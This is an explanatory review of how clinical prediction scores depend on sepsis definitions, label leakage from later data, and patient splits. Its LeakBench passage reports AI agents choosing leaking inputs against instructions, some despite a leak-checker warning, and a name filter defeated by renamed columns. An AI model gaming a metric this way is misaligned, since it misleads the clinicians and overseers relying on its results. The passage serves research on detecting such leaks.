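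Cohen and colleagues consider H1 the most clinically meaningful definition, since the disease consists of organ failure. They warn against treating H2 as the best just because it gives the highest scores.

### One model, three official definitions

Hospitals also have to choose between definitions that official bodies wrote for different purposes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated one model against three of them. The model is the second version of a widely used sepsis alert from the hospital record-system company Epic, and uses gradient-boosted trees that each hospital group trains on its own patients. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, trained it on about 250,000 encounters from 2023, with Sepsis-3 as the label. From March to August 2024, the model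 scored every adult every 15 minutes without showing doctors the scores.

The test covered 198,494 encounters, each counted once. Besides Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues used SEP-1, the basis of hospital quality reporting in the United States, and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed to track sepsis across the population. Precision and lead time, the hours between the alert and the onset, are calculated at a cutoff that balances missed cases against false alarms.

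| Definition | When onset starts | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | culture or antibiotics | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | signs of inflammation with organ failure | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| ASE | culture, antibiotics and organ failure | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

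The definition that gives the highest score depends on the metric. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, even though the hospitals trained the model on Sepsis-3. Sepsis-3 gives the highest AUPRC and precision, and Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best on it. But Sepsis-3 cases are the most common, which makes high precision easier to achieve. The AUPRC is about 13 times its chance level for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for ASE.

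The lead times mostly depend on when each definition places the onset of sepsis. The median time from arrival to onset was 5.8 hours under SEP-1, 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 1.7 under ASE. Half of the ASE patients met the definition within 1.7 hours of arrival, so no model could have warned of their sepsis more than 1.7 hours ahead.

The same results include a real case of easy negatives. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department. Of the 135,163 patients who went home from the emergency department, only 374 had sepsis. The rest make up 70% of all negatives, and most are easy to rank below a septic patient. AUPRC did not drop in the same way. It was 0.24 for all encounters and 0.26 for the admitted patients. The pattern was similar across triage levels. At the most urgent level, 18.2% of patients had sepsis,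 and the model had an AUROC of 0.74 and an AUPRC of 0.34. At level 4 of 5, 0.1% had sepsis, and the figures were 0.95 and 0.04.

Care setting has a similar effect. When Dutta and colleagues scored single predictions of sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Almost everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, so the readings are less useful for telling patients apart. The same model would therefore score much higher on an emergency department benchmark than on an intensive care one.

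They also kept only the predictions made before staff first ordered a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 while the AUPRC rose to 0.38. Losing information alone would normally lower both scores, so the restriction probably also removed many easy negatives, such as patients for whom staff never ordered the test.

The first version of Epic's model used the same coefficients at every hospital, so its published scores allow a rough comparison of outcome definitions. Dutta and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.63 from a study that used a definition based on SEP-1, 0.77 from one that used Sepsis-3 and 0.83 from one that used diagnosis codes. The hospitals also differed, so these studies can't show how much of the difference in scores came from the definitions.

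### What a meta-analysis can add

A meta-analysis can check whether the pattern holds across many models, though less cleanly. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) combined 98 models from 36 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the models whose labels came from diagnosis codes. This may be because codes mark the cases doctors eventually recognized, which tend to be clearer. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation and regard the definitions as different prediction targets.

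Their regressions give weaker support. They modelled the logit of the AUROC, $\ln(\text{AUROC}/(1-\text{AUROC}))$, so that predictions stay between 0 and 1. In a regression that adjusted for other features of data collection, such as sample size, Sepsis-3 had a coefficient of −0.677, which would lower an AUROC of 0.87 to about 0.77. The coefficient was −0.140 without any adjustment and −0.042 in the final combined model, where the same AUROC would fall by less than 0.01. Neither of these last two coefficients differs reliably from zero.

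The studies in the meta-analysis differ in hospitals, patients, inputs and horizons all at once, and the final model explained only about a third of the variation between them. The apparent advantages of particular algorithms also became uncertain in that model. The meta-analysis is therefore poor evidence about the size of any single effect. It is much more informative to change only the definition, as Cohen and colleagues did.

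### Data cleaning can change the cohort too

Some data-cleaning rules remove whole patients, though researchers usually describe cleaning as a technical step. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested eleven filters, mainly on MIMIC-III. They used hourly values of seven vital signs from the first 24 hours, or 168 cells per patient. A random forest predicted death in hospital and, separately, stays of more than three days in intensive care. They applied each filter on its own and compared the results with those on unfiltered data.

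| Filter | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Seven range filters, one per vital sign | deletes single readings outside a plausible range | differs between the two tasks; all seven together slightly lowered the score for long stays |
| Gap filling | estimates a missing hour from the three nearest readings | leaves the distribution of each vital sign almost unchanged |
| Long missing segment | drops patients who lack one vital sign for 10 hours in a row | large effect on predicting death |
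| Long gap | drops patients with no vital signs at all for 2 hours in a row | large effect on predicting death |
| High invalid data | drops patients with at least 10% of cells missing | large effect on predicting death; moves the average readings of those who died and those who survived apart |

The range filters are easy to defend, since one heart rate in the raw data was 9,999,999 beats per minute. Deleting 507 of nearly 1.16 million heart rate entries cut the standard deviation from 9,291.5 to 24.4 and left the median at 86. Subedar and colleagues would keep these filters even where the score drops, because a model shouldn't learn from impossible values.

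Filters that drop patients are riskier. A patient may have no readings for two hours because she is in an operating theatre or moving between units, and such patients are often sicker. Removing them changes the population that the score describes. The paper reports in one passage that all three of these filters make death much harder to predict, but in another that the high-invalid-data filter slightly raises accuracy and clearly raises F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Given this inconsistency, the study supports the claim that dropping patients changes the task, but it does not establish whether the task gets easier or harder.

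Subedar and colleagues propose using McNemar's test to detect such changes. The test uses only the patients whom one version of the model classifies correctly and the other incorrectly. If the p-value is below 0.0001, they conclude that the filter has changed the problem. This threshold is too easy to cross in a large database. Suppose two versions disagree on 2,000 of 46,000 patients, and one version is right on 1,150 of these. The p-value is far below 0.0001, but accuracy differs by only 0.7 percentage points. They also check whether a filter moves the average readings of the two outcome groups in different directions, which is more useful because it measures the size of the change.

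They did not compare several kinds of model, so their results don't show whether a filter can change which method scores best. Still, two papers that cleaned MIMIC-III differently may have solved tasks of different difficulty, which may be another reason the mortality cohorts rebuilt in 2017 did not match the published ones.

### Database, definition and model compared

van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB)*, a conference poster on the shared intensive care pipeline, argue that the dataset, the cohort definition and the preprocessing often matter more than the latest model. They tested the cohort definition by predicting sepsis in MIMIC-IV under three published definitions. Under the 2016 criteria of Seymour and colleagues, who helped to develop Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.792 and the AUPRC 0.061. A 2021 definition by Moor and colleagues gave 0.809 and 0.177.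 A 2016 definition by Calvert and colleagues gave 0.892 and 0.093.

The highest and lowest AUROCs differ by 0.10, about twice the largest gap between models under one onset rule in the study by Cohen and colleagues. The definition with the highest AUROC is the one that relies on a billing code, along with five hours of continuous signs of inflammation. This agrees with the high average for diagnosis codes in the meta-analysis. The definitions rank differently by AUPRC, with the 2021 definition far ahead, but the share of patients with sepsis also differs between definitions, so the AUPRCs don't measure difficulty on a common scale.

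Changing the database had a smaller effect. A GRU trained and tested on the same database to predict death in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.839 in Amsterdam, 0.848 in Bern (HiRID), 0.860 in eICU and 0.876 in MIMIC-IV. The pipeline uses the same task definition for all four databases, so this spread of 0.037 comes from differences in patients, care and record-keeping that shared code cannot remove.

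van de Water and colleagues give one score for each sepsis definition, so their poster can't show whether a different definition would also change which model wins. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues are the better evidence on that point.

### One definition for everyone, or several?

Cohen and colleagues want doctors and machine learning researchers to agree on a single standard for sepsis that programs can extract from records. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) took this approach for a set of intensive care tasks in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, defining the tasks with clinicians and releasing one pipeline that builds both the inputs and the labels.

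van de Water and colleagues reply that a single solution for all purposes is impossible in medicine. They prefer definitions that researchers can change and share as code. The three official sepsis definitions support them, because the definitions serve different users. A hospital that must report its care under SEP-1 gains little from a score under Sepsis-3. Any fixed standard would also age. Experts have revised the consensus definition of sepsis twice, and a revision of ASE was under consideration in 2026.

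A fixed definition probably does little harm if the aim is to rank methods, since the three models tested by Cohen and colleagues kept the same order under every onset rule. It also prevents researchers from choosing a definition that flatters their model. But a single definition is misleading if the aim is to tell a hospital how well a model will detect sepsis, because the same model's AUROC can differ by 0.09 between two official definitions on the same encounters.

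Reporting results under several definitions makes selective reporting easier. Three models and three onset rules give nine scores, and researchers can put the best one in the abstract. They can limit this by naming a main definition before they train anything and reporting the others beside it. They should also score every definition on the same patients, as Cohen and colleagues did when they applied the strictest exclusions throughout. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether scores differ because of the label or the cohort. Separate scores for large groups of patients whose outcomes are easy to predict, such as people sent home from the emergency department, would also help readers tell the two apart. Shared code for building the labels makes most of this easy.

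Rankings are less certain to hold across definitions when models score close together. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the LSTM led the Cox model under all three onset rules, but only by 0.006 to 0.013, and their confidence intervals overlapped or touched each time. With three models and at most 317 sepsis admissions in a test set, the study can't show whether such small leads would hold under another definition.

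## How does information from after the prediction time get into the inputs?

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs include facts that nobody knew at the prediction time. It happens easily because a research database contains the finished record, and a researcher can't always tell when staff could first read an entry. Even if two teams agree on the cohort and the outcome, leakage can lead them to report scores that no hospital could reproduce.

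### When each item becomes visible

The woman with pneumonia in the earlier examples arrived on a Monday and went home on Saturday. Suppose a model has to predict at 19:20 on Monday, as she leaves the emergency department, whether she will die in hospital. The table adds some invented laboratory tests to her record.

| Item | Time it describes | When staff can see it | Valid input at 19:20 on Monday? |
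|---|---|---|---|
| Triage vital signs | Mon 14:10 | Mon 14:10 | yes |
| Order for lactate and blood culture | Mon 15:00 | Mon 15:00 | yes, but it shows that a doctor suspects sepsis |
| First lactate result | Mon 15:10 (blood drawn) | Mon 16:00 | yes |
| Antibiotic | Mon 15:50 | Mon 15:50 | yes, with the same caution |
| Second lactate result | Mon 19:00 (blood drawn) | Mon 19:50 | no |
| Blood culture result | Mon 15:10 (blood drawn) | Wed 09:00 | no |
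| Last lactate of the stay | Fri 06:00 (blood drawn) | Fri 06:50 | no |
| Length of stay | Monday to Saturday | Saturday | no |
| Diagnosis code for pneumonia | the whole stay | after she goes home | no |

The second lactate and the blood culture are the easiest to get wrong. Staff drew the blood before 19:20, so a program that filters by draw time would include both results. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise using the time a result reached the system for inputs and the time of the draw for outcomes. The draw time is right for outcomes because the result describes the patient's state at that moment.

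The other leaks come from diagnosis codes and summaries of the whole stay. Treatments and test orders are a separate problem, because their timestamps can be valid.

### Diagnosis codes

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested how well diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs, "predict" death during the same admission. The study used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV version 2.2, and 8,417 of the admissions (2.0%) ended in death. It split the admissions by date into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and removed patients from the later sets if they also appeared in training.

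Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, gradient-boosted trees 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. According to Ramadan and colleagues, these scores were higher than those of published models that used the same data and many more kinds of input.

In the logistic regression, the code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220 (95% confidence interval 160 to 302), the code for palliative care by 98, and the code for brain death, which records the outcome itself, by 113. The largest odds ratio was 390, for bleeding around the brain with deep coma, but its interval of 29 to 5,284 is so wide that the exact figure means little. The random forest relied most on palliative care and the gradient-boosted trees on do-not-resuscitate status.

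A stranger code, for a superficial injury to the cornea, ranked 17th in the gradient-boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code is a sign of low risk. That is a guess, because this kind of ranking doesn't show whether a code raises or lowers the prediction.

To check how common the practice is, they searched Google Scholar for prediction studies on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, sorted them by citations per year, and read down the list until they had 100. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs. The documentation of both databases includes a warning that the codes are assigned after discharge.

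The 40.2% is the share of studies that used the codes, among well-cited papers only, and it doesn't measure how much the codes raised each score. Some of the 37 may have used codes mainly for chronic conditions such as diabetes, which doctors usually know about on arrival. The 0.976 comes from all hospital admissions, and most of those patients are easy to rank as lower risk than a dying patient. Codes alone are enough for an excellent score there, but the 0.976 can't be used to work out how much they raised another study's score.

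American hospitals flag whether a condition was present on admission, but coders add the flag after they assign the code, so it doesn't prove that anyone had made the diagnosis by then. Researchers also use discharge codes to choose patients. This doesn't leak later information into the inputs, but nobody could identify the cohort at the prediction time, as with the 48-hour gap in the ACES example. Albu and colleagues recommend selecting patients by the reason for admission or by codes from earlier admissions. Earlier codes are also safer as inputs, and Xie and colleagues used them this way in the emergency benchmark, which is among the 92 studies but not the 37.

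### Summaries of the whole stay

A summary such as the last laboratory value, the highest heart rate or the length of stay must use only data recorded by the prediction time, so the same column can be valid for one task and a leak in another. In the emergency benchmark, length of stay is a valid input for predicting return visits, because the model predicts as the patient leaves, but it would be a leak for predictions made at triage.

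In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) found such a leak in their own earlier work. Their neural network predicted death in hospital for MIMIC-IV patients who were still in intensive care after 48 hours. One of its inputs was the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows at hour 48, and longer stays go with more deaths in this group. The AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834 when they removed this input and rescaled the remaining patient inputs, so the 0.019 drop is only a rough measure of the leak.

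The earlier model had looked good partly because of the leak and partly because it was compared with a weak baseline. That baseline, a logistic regression, scored 0.769, while a properly built one reached 0.887 on later patients. The corrected and redesigned network scored 0.007 to 0.011 below gradient boosting on the MIMIC-IV test sets.

Researchers can also create a leak through the way they cut up the records, even if no column looks suspicious. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common design in which records of patients with sepsis run from admission to onset, while records of other patients run from admission to discharge. The time since admission then reveals the label, as do events near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator.

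### Treatments that follow a suspicion

The woman's doctor ordered a blood culture at 15:00, and the order was visible immediately, so a model predicting at 19:20 may use it. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, therefore distinguish such inputs from leakage in the strict sense. They are concerned that a model can score well by repeating a doctor's judgement, a concern the doctors' orders in MC-BEC also raised.

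Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, also call this label leakage, and measured it for the first version of Epic's sepsis alert. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. For each hospitalization, they took the model's highest score before a cutoff, then moved the cutoff earlier.

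| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| all, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| before the first sign of treatment (antibiotics, fluids, blood culture or lactate test) | 0.47 | 20% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. So even when the model predicted sepsis before the patient met the criteria, the prediction often came after staff had placed such an order.

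The 0.47, which is below chance, probably makes the model look weaker than it is. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria after 5 hours, and the median patient without it stayed 86 hours. The model gives a score every 20 minutes, or about 15 scores in 5 hours and 260 in 86. If Kamran and colleagues took the highest score over the full stay for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to get a high score.

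*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, however, reports that the second version of the alert had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four American health systems, and 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order were counted. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they cut off predictions at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order.

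The model may have improved, but the definition of sepsis onset probably matters too. Dutta and colleagues set Sepsis-3 onset at the time of the culture or antibiotics, so a cutoff at those orders removes very little. Kamran and colleagues used a definition based on SEP-1 and ASE, under which treatment often comes well before onset.

Deleting the orders from the inputs doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues point out that a worried nurse also measures vital signs more often, so the number of readings also reflects that suspicion. They recommend scoring the model separately on predictions made before the first recorded sign of concern, and repeating the analysis with different choices of sign.

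### Do AI agents use leaking inputs?

AI agents now build clinical models with little supervision and choose the inputs themselves. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose inputs that contain information from after the prediction time. Every task was to predict death in hospital, using data from three sources: synthetic admissions, 430,731 real admissions from MIMIC-IV, and about 1.8 million from 12 Chinese hospitals.

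A much-quoted pair of numbers from this work, an AUPRC of 0.242 without leaking inputs and 0.444 with them, comes from the same group's separate study of real hospital deaths, not from MIMIC-IV or an AI agent. Bao and colleagues used the pair to decide how strong to make the leaks in their invented data, where the leaking inputs are procedures, length of stay and complications that arose after admission.

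In an experiment on MIMIC-IV, the prediction time was 24 hours after admission. Adding later laboratory results, length of stay and procedures to the inputs raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07. The AUPRC rose more because only 2.0% of patients died. If 2 of 100 patients die, an AUROC of 0.90 means that an average of 9.8 of the 98 survivors rank above a patient who dies. At 0.97, the average is 2.9. The 0.07 increase therefore removes more than two thirds of the survivors ranked above a typical death, and precision depends on how many of them there are.

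The agent experiments used the invented data. The table shows in how many runs an agent chose at least one leaking input.

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize AUROC, with no prediction time given | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
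| The same, with a warning that a checker will look for leaks | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

The first row is weak evidence of bad behaviour, because an agent that hasn't been given a prediction time can't break the rule against using later information. A simple program that adds whichever input most improves the validation score picked the same leaking columns, whether that score was AUROC or AUPRC. The newer agents followed the rule every time once they were given it. Claude noticed that the leaking columns raised the AUROC and left them out without being told to, though three runs are too few to conclude much.

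Bao and colleagues also compared ways of catching a leak. A filter that looks for suspicious column names found the leak in 10 of 10 runs, and in none after they gave the columns other names, such as "severity index" for length of stay. A check on where each column comes from still found it every time. That check marks each source column $j$ as available at the prediction time ($A_j = 1$) or not ($A_j = 0$), and gives a column computed from several others the value

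$$A_{\text{derived}} = \min_j A_j$$

so one late source is enough to disqualify it. A column with no stated source fails. The check can still be fooled by a false statement of the source, and no clinical experts have yet validated the availability marks. For the Chinese hospitals these marks rely on the present-on-admission flag, which Ramadan and colleagues consider unsafe in American data.

### How large are these leaks?

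Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, compared five ways that test data can influence training. The comparison used identical conditions, with six small public datasets, two synthetic ones and three kinds of model. The study leaves out leaks through timing and uses no hospital records, so it is useful here mainly for judging how large the effects of leakage can be.

| Leak | Data | Average change in AUROC |
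|---|---|---|
| Later laboratory results, length of stay and procedures | MIMIC-IV, death in hospital | +0.07 |
| Total length of intensive care stay | MIMIC-IV, death after hour 48 | about +0.02 |
| Replacing a category with its average outcome, test labels included | general | +0.024 |
| Choosing inputs with the help of test labels | general | +0.019 |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set | general | +0.015 |
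| Scaling with test data included | general | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with a median that includes test data | general | −0.001 |

The rows come from tasks of different difficulty, so their order is only approximate. A carelessly computed median does almost no harm here, but any step that uses the labels is harmful. Replacing categories with their average outcome is worst when categories are rare. Sharma found a gain of 0.059 with about two cases per category and 0.006 with fifty. Hospital data contain thousands of rare codes, so this mistake could do a lot of harm.

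### A shared benchmark can stop a leak or spread it

When a benchmark fixes the inputs, a decision to leave something out applies to everyone who uses them. Wang and colleagues left diagnosis codes out of MIMIC-Extract, so nobody who keeps to its standard inputs can repeat the mistake of the 37 studies.

A mistake in the shared code spreads just as widely. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) documents a case outside medicine, in a public benchmark for predicting how networks change over time. Its evaluation code gives the model the correct answers right after scoring, before they would be available in reality. It also lets through some connections dated after the prediction time. The early answers can help only methods that use past labels as inputs, so the leak may change the ranking as well as the scores.

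Clinical benchmarks run the same risk. If shared code timestamped laboratory results by when the blood was drawn, a model that uses every result would gain an advantage over a bedside score based on vital signs. The comparison would look fair because both were tested on the same patients, but the model's lead could come from results that were not yet available at the prediction time.

### Auditing the inputs of a task

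Most of these leaks can be found before training, with a procedure that combines the advice above:

1. Write down the prediction time and who would act on the prediction.
2. List every input with its source columns and the time each value entered the record. Drop anything without such a time, or take it from earlier admissions only.
3. Apply the same test to the rules that select patients and to the start and end of each record.
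4. Rebuild a few patients' records as they stood at the prediction time, and ask a clinician whether anything in them looks too early.
5. Train a model on each doubtful input alone, including time since admission. If one scores surprisingly well, remove it, refit the same model, and report the change in both AUROC and AUPRC.
6. If the model is meant to warn doctors early, score it again on predictions made before the first related test or treatment order.
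7. Publish the list from step 2 with the code. Ramadan and colleagues ask for a short statement of this kind in every paper.

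## How should patients be divided between training and test sets?

Even if every input is available at prediction time, a score can mislead because of how researchers choose the test patients. They usually divide hospital records in one of four ways, and each tests something different about the model.

| Split | Rule | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random by visit | Each visit goes to either side at random | How well does the model predict another visit to this hospital, often by a patient it has already trained on? |
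| Patient-disjoint | All of a patient's visits go to the same side | How well does it do on new patients at this hospital? |
| Temporal | Earlier visits go to training, later ones to testing | How well will it do here next year? |
| By hospital | All visits to a hospital go to the same side | How well will it do at a hospital that supplied no training data? |

Suppose the woman with pneumonia arrived in November and returns to the same department in March. A random split by visit may put her November visit in the test set and her March visit in the training set. A patient-disjoint split puts both visits in the same set. A temporal split at New Year trains on the November visit and tests on the March one. A split by hospital puts both visits in the same set as every other visit to that hospital.

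### Patients on both sides of the emergency benchmark

Xie and colleagues split their emergency benchmark by visit, and the test set, a fifth of the visits, included 65,169 patients. The database had 216,877 patients before exclusions, so a fifth of the patients would be at most 43,375. The test set has about 21,800 more because patients with many visits are more likely to have at least one drawn.

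The same figures give a minimum for the overlap. A patient appears only in the test set if all of her visits land there, which has a 20% chance for someone with one visit, 4% with two and under 1% with three. The test set should therefore contain at most about 43,375 people with no training visits, which leaves at least 21,800 who are in both sets. These limits are inferred from published counts. The instructions in the *mimic4ed benchmark* repository mention only that the data are split into a training file and a test file.

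Knauer and Rodner's published count of training patients raises the minimum number of patients in both sets to 30,880, or 47% of test patients. Most patients who are only in the test set have a single visit there, so those in both sets probably account for 60% or more of test visits.

Overlap helps a model that has nearly memorised some of its training cases. The woman has the same chronic illnesses and is almost the same age at both visits, so a flexible model may give her November visit a risk close to the outcome of her March visit. The March visit also contains information that a model running in November could not have trained on. It shows that she survived the November admission, and its count of hospital stays in the past year includes that admission.

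### How much does overlap raise a score?

Nobody seems to have published the emergency models' scores under both kinds of split, or a similar comparison for other hospital visit records. The closest measurements come from studies that recorded the same people repeatedly.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) compares two ways of splitting voice recordings for models that detect Parkinson's disease. Splitting the recordings at random gave an AUROC of 0.892, while keeping each person's recordings in the same set gave 0.780. With pooled predictions from ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation, the estimated gap was 0.200 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.330). This estimate is rough because some groups of test patients included only one or two people without the disease.

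Parkinson's is close to a worst case, because every recording of a person has the same label, so a model that recognises the voice can give the right label without detecting the disease. According to *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), a model mostly learns to identify the person when the same people are in both the training and test sets. Hospital outcomes differ from visit to visit, so recognising a patient helps a model less and probably inflates its test score less. Predicting return visits may be the most affected of the three emergency tasks, since people who come back often tend to keep doing so.

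A second study, *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026), separates two sources of inflation. Its models train on short windows cut from patients' recordings. The table gives the models' normalised squared error, where lower is better, under three splits.

| Model | Random windows | Same recordings, no shared data | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
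| GRU | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.246 |

Removing the overlap between training and test windows accounts for only part of the increase in error. For the GRU, most of the increase came from testing on people who were not in the training data. Among 54 participants with more than one recording, the GRU's error was lower when another of their recordings was in the training data (0.156) than when none was (0.218).

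The choice of split also changed which model performed best. The GRU had the lowest error on random windows but did worse than both the transformer and the perceptron on new patients. Its error was 60% higher on new patients than on random windows, compared with 13% higher for the linear model. Flexible models can store more about individuals, so they benefit more when the same patients appear in both the training and test sets. This overlap may also explain some of the small lead of gradient boosting and the perceptron over logistic regression in the emergency benchmark. Rerunning the published code with a patient-disjoint split would show whether it does.

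### Patient-disjoint splits

Many recent studies on MIMIC-IV split by patient. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), for example, assigns 291,702 patients to training, 36,463 to validation and 36,462 to testing. Johnson and colleagues also withheld whole patients for their internal emergency test set, so the public data contain no records of those patients.

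Even when no patient is in both the training and test sets, some test cases still depend on one another. *Representation Before Training* (2026) has a patient-level test set of 85,057 hospital stays by 37,234 patients. Three quarters of the stays (63,897) belong to patients with at least two in the set, who average four each. A model that is wrong about one of these patients is likely to be wrong on several stays. Resampling stays to compute a confidence interval treats them as independent and makes the interval too narrow, so researchers should resample patients, with all of their stays.

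Some researchers deliberately allow patients to appear in both sets. *Language Models Are An Effective Patient Representation Learning Technique* (2020) trains on data up to the end of 2015 and tests on data from August 2016 to August 2017, and the same patient can be in both periods. The argument is that each example is a patient at a particular time, and the times don't overlap. A hospital that installs a model will also use it on returning patients whose earlier visits helped to train it.

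This is a good argument for a split by date, because a returning patient's training visits all come before their test visits. It doesn't justify a random split by visit, which can also train on a patient's later visits. Deleting returning patients from a temporal test set, as Ramadan and colleagues did in their study of diagnosis codes, also removes many chronically ill people and leaves a population unlike the one the hospital treats. Separate scores for new and returning patients would show how much the model's performance depends on having a patient's earlier visits in the training data.

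### The dates in MIMIC

A temporal split needs real dates, which MIMIC's custodians hide to protect patients. They shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200, so the order of that patient's visits and the gaps between them stay correct. Two patients with the same shifted visit date may have visited years apart, so sorting all patients' visits by date does not put them in their real order.

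MIMIC-IV partly remedies this by giving, for each patient, one shifted year, called the anchor year, and the three-year period in which that year really fell. If a patient's anchor year is 2150 and her period is 2014–2016, a visit dated 2153 took place three years after the anchor year, between 2017 and 2019. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) uses the middle of the period for chest X-rays from the same hospital, which would put this visit in 2018, at most one year from the true year.

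A simpler method assigns all of a patient's records to the period of her anchor year. No patient then appears in both training and test sets, but the 2153 visit would be placed in 2014–2016, so later visits can end up in the training data. The problem is smaller if each patient contributes only one stay. Uddin and colleagues designed their intensive care study this way, using 20,247 stays from the 2008–2016 periods for development and two later test sets of 6,142 stays (2017–2019) and 4,753 stays (2020–2022). They note that a stay can still fall in a year adjacent to its assigned period.

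MIMIC-III has no such periods, but its records can be placed before or after the software change of 2008. *Deep Kernel Learning for Mortality Prediction in the Face of Temporal Shift* (2022) trains on patients from the older system, tests on 7,689 from the newer one, and excludes anyone found in both. Datasets with real dates don't need these workarounds. LKS-CHART, which covers admissions to a general internal medicine ward, uses admissions before December 2017 for training, those from the following year for validation, and later ones for testing.

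The emergency benchmark has no temporal split. Researchers could make a rough one, because the emergency visits use the same patient identifiers as MIMIC-IV, which links them to the three-year periods.

### What happens to scores in later years?

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to use the real year of each MIMIC-III record. They used the first intensive care stays, each at least 36 hours long, of 21,877 patients over 15. Their models used the first 24 hours of data to predict death in intensive care and, separately, a stay of more than three days.

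They tested four models on several versions of the inputs. The raw version kept 181 laboratory and vital sign variables under the software's own item numbers, and the grouped version merged them by hand into 68 clinical concepts, much as MIMIC-Extract does. In the main experiment, they retrained each model every year on all earlier years and tested it on the next year. The table gives the AUROC for death in intensive care, averaged over the test years from 2003, and the largest fall from the first test year.

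| Model | Average, raw | Average, grouped | Largest fall, raw | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw inputs, the models' scores dropped sharply in 2008, when the columns they relied on went empty. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of data from the new system. Grouping the variables by hand removed most of the drop and moved logistic regression from last place to second. Two automatic methods of combining variables worked less well.

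Random splits overstated how well the models performed on later years, mainly when the inputs were raw. With raw inputs, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on a random split, compared with 0.76 when the test years came after the training years. With grouped inputs, which kept the same meaning throughout, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85. The smaller gap suggests that the software change lowered performance more than changes in patients or medicine did. The training data grew tenfold between the first and last test years, but the scores with grouped inputs barely rose.

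*AI Gone Astray* (2022) found a similar problem in newer data, so grouping the measurements does not remove every such break. Yang, Karstens and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis six hours ahead, then tested them on each later period. One set of inputs imitated Epic's sepsis alert. Another, based on a Dascena product, had only age and six vital signs. The table gives AUROCs. In the random split column, the training and test patients came from all years.

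| Model and inputs | Random split | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Epic-style | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
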